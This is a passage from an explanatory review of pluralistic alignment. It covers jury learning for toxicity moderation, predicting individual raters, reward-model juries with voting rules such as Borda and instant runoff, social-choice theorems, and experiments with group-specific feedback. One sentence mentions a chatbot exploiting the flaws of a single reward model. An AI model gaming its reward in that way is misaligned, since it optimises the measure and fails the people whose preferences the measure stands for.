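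Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, examined this with 5,002 raters from the same toxicity dataset. They gave each rater a separate head, as in *Dealing with Disagreements*, then added layers shared by members of the same group. As a control, they assigned raters to groups at random. For women's ratings, the macro-F1 score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. They found no significant difference for any gender, age, education or sexual orientation group they tested.

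So once a model has a rater's own ratings, knowing these facts about the rater seems to add little. Orlikowski and colleagues also note that Gordon and colleagues compared their full jury learning system with one that had only group information, but never with one that had only individual information. The group embeddings may therefore have done very little to lower the full system's error to 0.61.

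Two years later, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, and 2,614 raters across five tasks, including judgments of politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an ID number for each rater improved them far more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For raters absent from the training data, demographics barely helped.

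The original improvement was largest for raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. The model seems to have used unusual combinations to identify individual raters.

Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite. Demographic descriptions reduced their model's error from 0.88 to 0.79, while identification numbers raised it to 0.92. They suspect that a language model makes poor use of a number that means nothing as text. Their best result, an error of 0.69 with both demographics and survey answers, may come partly from recognising individual raters, because fewer than 9% of the complete sets of answers belonged to more than one rater. But that can't be the whole explanation, because three of the questions were enough to reach 0.79, and an average of 31 raters shared each combination of answers to those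 three.

Demographics can matter for a jury even if they predict individuals poorly. Suppose two groups of equal size score a comment 0.9 and 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Group membership explains only about 2% of the variation between people, but juries from the first group will usually find the comment acceptable and juries from the second will usually find it toxic. The mean of a single twelve-person jury has a standard deviation of 0.29, almost as large as the gap between the groups, so drawing only one jury would often hide the difference, whereas the median of 100 juries is much more stable.

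To avoid the ecological fallacy, Gordon and colleagues model individuals and show how members of a group differ. They concede that the final verdict can still hide those differences. A jury seat also represents only the members of a group who are in the dataset. Models predict new raters badly from demographics, so a platform that wants its own members on the jury should probably ask some of them to rate comments.

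### Predicting individuals, especially dissenters

Jury learning depends on how accurately it predicts individual jurors. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent results on such predictions, from four datasets in the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition. The table shows the error in predicting individual raters, where 0 is perfect. The baseline always guesses the most common label, and Opt-ICL is the overall winner.

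| Task | Raters | Baseline | Opt-ICL | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reply ironic? | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| How sarcastic is this reply? | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Are these questions paraphrases? | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Predictions were best on the two datasets in which the same four people had rated almost everything and explained their answers. The irony task is closer to comment moderation because hundreds of crowd workers judged short posts from Twitter and Reddit. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline on that task, and it reduced the error rate by less than three percentage points.

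Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, built the winning system on Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google. To predict a rater's answer, they put as many of that rater's earlier ratings as would fit into the prompt, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. Including only one earlier rating raised the error on sarcasm from 0.156 to 0.185, while removing the rater's demographics left it unchanged. On irony, the error rose to 0.305 with one earlier rating and to 0.295 without demographics. This fits the finding that people's past judgments predict their answers better than their demographics do.

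Predicting individual raters' labels also worked well for estimating vote shares. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the competition's second-placed system, which predicted each rater's label from that rater's earlier labels and then combined the predictions into a soft label. The top three systems all worked this way. However, every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't test how well such systems predict new raters' labels.

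Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for the people a jury is meant to include. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 datasets and compared the errors for different raters within each dataset. The algorithms did worse on raters who often disagreed with others. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by 0.025 times the square of the rating scale's range. On a scale from 0 to 4, that adds 0.4 to the squared error, which would raise a typical error of 1 point to about 1.2. The number of ratings a rater had supplied made no significant difference to the error.

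The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out each family of algorithms in turn, so it does not depend on the simple averages, which are bound to do badly on dissenters. Careless raters could partly explain it, because a rater who answers at random will disagree with others and be impossible to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. This could be self-defeating for a jury, since raters who set aside their own opinions to follow the guidelines are easier to predict only because the disagreement the jury was meant to represent is gone.

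When a model has little data on a rater or a small group, it relies on data from people who seem similar, which probably pulls dissenting jurors' predicted scores towards everyone else's. Suppose the members of group B would score the comment 1.7, but the model has learned only half of their difference from group A and predicts 1.2. B then needs eight seats instead of four to bring the jury's mean above 1. Drawing 100 juries doesn't help, because the same error affects all of them.

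Gordon and colleagues recognise this danger and offer two safeguards. The interface blocks seats for a group with too few raters and prompts the moderator to collect more data. They also compared errors across groups, and the mean absolute error varied little among the four racial groups in the table, from 0.57 to 0.65. But this measure doesn't show whether the predictions for a group are consistently too high or too low, which matters because consistent errors don't cancel out over twelve seats the way errors in both directions largely do.

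### Who picks the jury

Jury learning gives a lot of power to the person who chooses the jury's makeup. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this person could leave out a group with a stake in the decision, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They claim that the procedure is better, but not that its results will be fair. They argue that an ordinary classifier has a jury too. In this dataset, that jury is 74% White, and nobody chose it deliberately or had to justify it.

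"Jury Learning" recommends that platforms publish the composition of their juries and let people object to it. The paper compares these objections to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side removed a juror on improper grounds. In the paper's example, the owner of a news-sharing site invites community members to try out different juries and agree on one. These proposals are sensible, but the method doesn't require anyone to follow them.

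A company could also use the tool that explains verdicts to rig them. If it wanted a certain kind of comment to stay up, it could search for the smallest change of seats that produced this result, then present the new jury as an ordinary adjustment. Publishing the seats would not expose every manipulation, because the company could change the threshold instead. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9, for example, would make the jury of nine and three find the comment toxic without any change in its membership.

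Fleisig and colleagues' automatic selection removes some of this discretion, but it still depends on deciding that the targeted group's opinion should carry special weight. That decision is easy to defend for slurs but harder for criticism of a religion or a political party, because the people criticised have an interest in suppressing it.

Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms will use juries to avoid blame for their own decisions. They insist that the organisation deploying a classifier remains responsible for it. They leave open which comments should go to a jury and how much its verdict should count relative to a human moderator's judgment.

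### What raters give up

The system needs detailed data about its raters to fill seats by group. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, the toxicity dataset records raters' sexual orientation, religion, political affiliation and past experience of toxic content. An Indonesian hate speech dataset also records disability and presidential vote.

Removing names gives raters limited protection because so many combinations of answers are unique. The jury interface exposes raters further by showing a juror's background alongside all of their ratings. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms make the interface public so that anyone can see how different juries would decide. This would help outsiders check the system, but the current interface would also publish the raters' profiles.

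*Jury Learning* acknowledges the conflict between privacy and accountability but does not resolve it. It proposes warning raters that others may be able to recover their personal details, and it points to differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. The noise would probably harm predictions most for small groups, which already have the least data.

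Another option is to ask fewer or less intrusive questions. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rater's race, the kinds of online media they use, and whether they think toxic posts are a problem together predicted ratings as well as the full set of demographics. Their tests of single questions are less convincing. A model given only the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, worse than the 0.88 of a model given no information about the rater, so differences in how well training worked may have affected how the questions ranked.

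Less intrusive questions can help predict a rater's score, but they can't always establish whether the rater belongs to a group the jury is meant to include. A platform that wants gay raters to judge homophobic comments has to know which raters are gay, and in some countries it would be dangerous for them to say so.

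## Juries of reward models that choose an assistant's replies

Jury learning, as Gordon and colleagues designed it, judges a comment that somebody has already written. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a jury for an assistant, which also has to write the reply. Each juror is a reward model that imitates one rater. The assistant drafts several replies, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Developers add new jurors as opinions change.

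### A juror made of a few weights

A separate reward model for every rater would need far more comparisons than most raters supply. Freedman therefore uses low-rank reward modelling, which assumes that people's preferences differ in only a few ways. All raters share K reward functions, v₁ to v_K, and each rater n has K weights that set how much each function counts:

Rₙ(y) = wₙ₁v₁(y) + … + wₙ_K v_K(y)

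Training on comparisons tagged with each rater's identity fits the reward functions and the raters' weights together. Adding a juror then requires estimating only K new weights. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and others in which ten comparisons were enough to do this.

In Freedman's experiment, the shared functions score replies on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One question is whether women should have the same rights as men, and a candidate reply that heaven set men over women scores 0, −2, 1, 1, 2 and 1. A typical sixteenth-century traditionalist in the simulation has weights of 0.5, −1, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, so this juror gives the reply 0 + 2 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 7.2. A typical twenty-first-century progressive gives it −3.6. Another reply, that women should get the vote in orderly steps because of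 their war work, gets 3.1 from the traditionalist and 2.4 from the progressive, which makes it a possible compromise.

The vote uses only the order of the scores, so a juror with a strong preference has no more influence than one with a weak preference.

### A vote across five centuries

Freedman calls the implementation a proof of concept, and all of its data are artificial. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 78 answers to nine moral questions, and two fresh copies rated every answer on the six concerns. Freedman set the moral weights of sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century populations by hand, with two camps in each. Simulated raters from these populations each made 20 comparisons, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the method estimated their weights from those choices. On new questions, the estimated weights ranked 86% to 91% of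 answer pairs in the same order as the raters' true weights.

This test was easy because the method already had the right six concerns and correctly assumed how the raters would err. Freedman did not try the harder step of learning the shared functions from real people's comparisons.

Each jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times. She compared four voting rules. Plurality, which counts first choices, is a simple baseline. Borda represents standard RLHF, and Copeland counts a reply's majority wins over the other replies. Her main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the reply with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each juror's next choice. The table shows the most frequent winner for a jury with ten members from each century, and how many of the 200 draws it won.

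| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights for women? | Men rule by divine order (55%) | Men rule by divine order (67%) | Votes for women in orderly steps (66%) | Votes for women in orderly steps (66%) |
| Husband as head of the household? | Yes, as a king rules a realm (47%) | Yes, as a king rules a realm (41%) | Yes, but he should listen first (70%) | Yes, but he should listen first (80%) |
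| Should the state punish witches? | Yes (63%) | Yes (88%) | Yes (93%) | Yes (81%) |

The voting rule changed the answer to two of the three questions. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven cases out of nine. The rule probably matters more for a divided jury because a reply can then be the first choice of many jurors and still rank near the bottom for everyone else. Three questions are too few to show how often this happens. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. The most frequent instant-runoff winner on marriage won only 41% of the time, so another 30 people from the same populations would often have chosen a different reply.

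The witchcraft result shows a limit of the simulation, which represents jurors by weights on moral concerns and leaves out their beliefs about facts. A jury drawn only from the twentieth century also voted to punish witches under all four rules, though few real people from that century would have agreed, mainly because they didn't believe in witches. Two people with identical values will disagree about witch trials if only one thinks witches exist. Freedman acknowledges that the winners within each century largely follow from her hand-written weights.

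She also did not compare the juries with a single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons, so the experiment can't show that a jury does better. And it did not test her argument that the flaws of a diverse jury would be harder for a chatbot to exploit than those of one reward model.

### Replacing the jurors as opinions change

To update the jury, developers put a small set of the original questions to new people and estimate those people's weights, leaving the shared functions alone. Freedman proposes keeping the jurors from the latest ω rounds of recruitment and dropping older ones. She proves that the distance between the jury's weights and the current population's is at most the sum of three errors. One comes from estimating each juror's weights, another from having a limited number of jurors, and the last from jurors going out of date. This last error is at most

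(ω − 1)δ / 2

where δ is the furthest the population's values can move between rounds. If δ is 0.1, keeping five rounds of jurors adds at most 0.2. Keeping one round adds nothing but leaves a fifth as many jurors. Extra jurors help slowly, though. With six shared functions, at the rate Freedman expects, halving the bound on the sampling error takes more than 32 times as many jurors.

The theorem concerns the jurors' weights, but a small change in weights can change the winner of a close vote. It also covers only values that the old shared functions can express. If people began to care strongly about privacy and none of those functions measured it, new jurors' weights could not reflect the change. Developers would then have to learn new functions, the resource-intensive step that the method is meant to avoid.

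### One request under four rules

Choosing a voting rule also means choosing whose preferences count, and by how much. Suppose people ask an assistant how to spend an afternoon in a city, and the assistant has no information about them. Reply A is a short list of sights. Reply B adds directions and a note on which stations have lifts. Reply C is a complete step-free route. The utilities are illustrative.

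| | Confident travellers (60%) | First-time visitors (25%) | Wheelchair users (15%) | Borda count | Mean utility | Lowest group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: list of sights | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 3.85 | 0 |
| B: list with directions | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.625 | 4.20 | 3 |
| C: step-free route | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.275 | 4.40 | 2 |

Plurality chooses A, the favourite of 60%. Instant runoff and Copeland also choose A, since a reply that a majority ranks first always wins under both. Borda chooses B, which nobody ranks last. Mean utility chooses C, because the wheelchair users' gain outweighs everyone else's small losses. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group chooses B, as Borda does.

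That last rule comes from *MaxMin-RLHF*, which takes it from egalitarian theories of social choice. The method learns a reward model for each group by alternately sorting the feedback into groups and refitting each group's model. The chatbot it trains may mix replies if that helps the worst-off group. Mixing wouldn't help here, because B already gives first-time visitors 3, the most they can get from any reply.

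*MaxMin-RLHF* also proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers train on a single reward model. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If two groups are equally distinctive, the bound is about twice as high for a group of 15% as for one of 60%, because 1 − η is 0.85 for the first and 0.40 for the second. In an illustration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not make them concise.

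### What the rules need to know about utilities

Plurality and Borda need only each person's ranking. Mean utility also needs a common unit, so that a gain of 1 means the same for everybody. If wheelchair users felt the same but used less of the scale, reporting 0, 1.5 and 5, the means would be 3.85, 3.98 and 3.65, and B would win instead of C.

The worst-off rule depends on how well off each group is, which is harder to establish. Suppose first-time visitors rated every reply 5 points higher. Each group's gaps between replies would stay the same, and C would still have the highest mean. But the lowest utilities would become 0, 3 and 4, so the rule would choose C instead of B.

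Comparisons can't reveal such a shift. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about training one policy for several types of user. Under weak conditions, a weighted average is the only way to combine the types' rewards that ranks replies the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. The worst-off rule therefore can't be used when comparisons are the only evidence. It could be used with ratings of single replies, provided that all groups mean the same thing by "acceptable". Shirali and colleagues consider it natural to weight each person equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

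Developers can't recover the average from anonymous votes either, so they need some information about the raters. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two votes by the same person is enough to estimate how widely preferences vary, which allows an approximate correction to DPO. An exact method exists if every type of user votes on every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

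To see why this works, suppose one group assigns reply X a value 1 higher than reply Y, and another group assigns Y a value 4 higher than X. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both vote for Y with probability 0.269 × 0.982, or 0.264, and both vote for X with probability 0.731 × 0.018, or 0.013. The odds that a unanimous vote favours Y are therefore about 20 to 1, or e³, where 3 is the net preference for Y (4 − 1). Unanimous votes reflect the net preference because people with weak preferences often vote against them. If each group always voted for its favourite, this pair would never produce a unanimous vote and the method would learn nothing from it.

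Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, every exact method of this direct kind must discard the disagreements. They tested this on HH-RLHF conversations with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text. Training DPO only on votes where the simulated users agreed raised its match with the true average preference from 67.4% to 71.7%. They suggest that it is more practical to train a reward model for each type and average the scores. Freedman's jurors could supply those scores only if their weights were on a common scale, which her voting rules don't require.

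### What voting theory promises and rules out

No voting rule avoids every problem. An and Du point to Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only voters' views of those two, and avoid giving one voter all the power.

Borda fails the condition about comparing two options, which matters when an assistant drafts its own candidates. Suppose the assistant in the travel example writes a second version of A, and people split evenly over which version is better. A's Borda count falls from 0.600 to 0.567, but B's falls further, from 0.625 to 0.550, so A now wins. Under plurality, adding versions of A can instead make it lose. With three equally popular versions of A, each gets 20% of the first choices, and B wins with 25%. Instant runoff picks a version of A in both cases, which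 is why Freedman prefers it.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, regard near-duplicate replies as a natural problem for language models, which tend to produce many wordings of the same answer. Their survey describes a fix by Procaccia and others for Bradley–Terry training, which gives a reply less weight when there are many others like it. This guarantees that adding another paraphrase hardly changes the scores. The guarantee depends on how developers measure similarity, because two answers with nearly the same words can differ in a detail that a wheelchair user needs.

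The survey reports a proof by Ge and others that a linear reward model trained on everyone's comparisons can disagree with a unanimous preference, ranking one reply below another even though every rater prefers it. Such a model scores a reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, so other pairs can have more influence on the weights than the pair the raters agree on. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that agreement with the majority can fail in the same setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) cites a linear rule based on Copeland's that guarantees both kinds of agreement, and examines the trade-offs of imposing them.

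A jury of separate models partly avoids this failure because it fits each juror before combining their votes. If every juror ranks B above C, none of Freedman's four rules can choose C. But this guarantee applies only to the jurors' estimates of the raters' rankings, and her simulated jurors got 9% to 14% of pairs in the wrong order.

Juries are also limited by how much information developers collect from each person, since a single comparison per person can't show whether a split reflects indifference or lasting disagreement. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of voter types under mild assumptions. Developers would then be able to apply whichever rule they chose for combining preferences, and this requires much less data than a full profile of every rater.

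### Feedback from different social groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26) measured how much such choices change a trained model, which these theorems don't show. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each person rated five replies on five-point scales, and each reply had about three raters. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of these ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results after checking that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

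On average, men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the scale. Raters also disagreed a lot within groups, where agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 (1 is perfect).

The choice of group had modest effects on the models. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. These results don't show that the models trained on men's, conservatives' or Black participants' ratings served people worse. The emotional awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose standard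 may be closer to that of White or liberal raters.

The handling of disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

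Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this could be due to the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 replies. Full agreement was rare, so the version that required it presumably had very little to train on. Averaging is the more telling comparison, because it leaves one label per reply and doesn't preserve disagreement, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. The main benefit may therefore come from recording how toxic people found a reply overall.

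The rating scale mattered less than the optimisation method. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198, although the yes-or-no version also excluded neutral ratings. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and improved emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation, which rewards replies that score above the average of a sampled batch, lowered toxicity by 0.020 and improved emotional awareness by 0.029.

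The optimisation method and the handling of disagreement both had larger effects than the choice of social group. Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results support keeping more than the majority's rating, but lower toxicity is just one goal, which people share, and a single model judged it. The study didn't ask raters in the minority whether they preferred the new replies.

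### Majority labels in deployed systems

Freedman's juries voted only in simulation, and Ali and colleagues trained their models for research. But Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that developers of many prominent deployed systems deliberately reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training and treat the minority votes as noise. Bachmann and colleagues add that a small number of people still make many of the consequential design decisions centrally.

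Reducing votes to majority labels also changes the reward model's voting rule from Borda to Copeland. In the travel example, a reward model trained on all the votes would score B highest, but one trained on majority labels would score A highest, because A wins both of its contests by 60 to 40.
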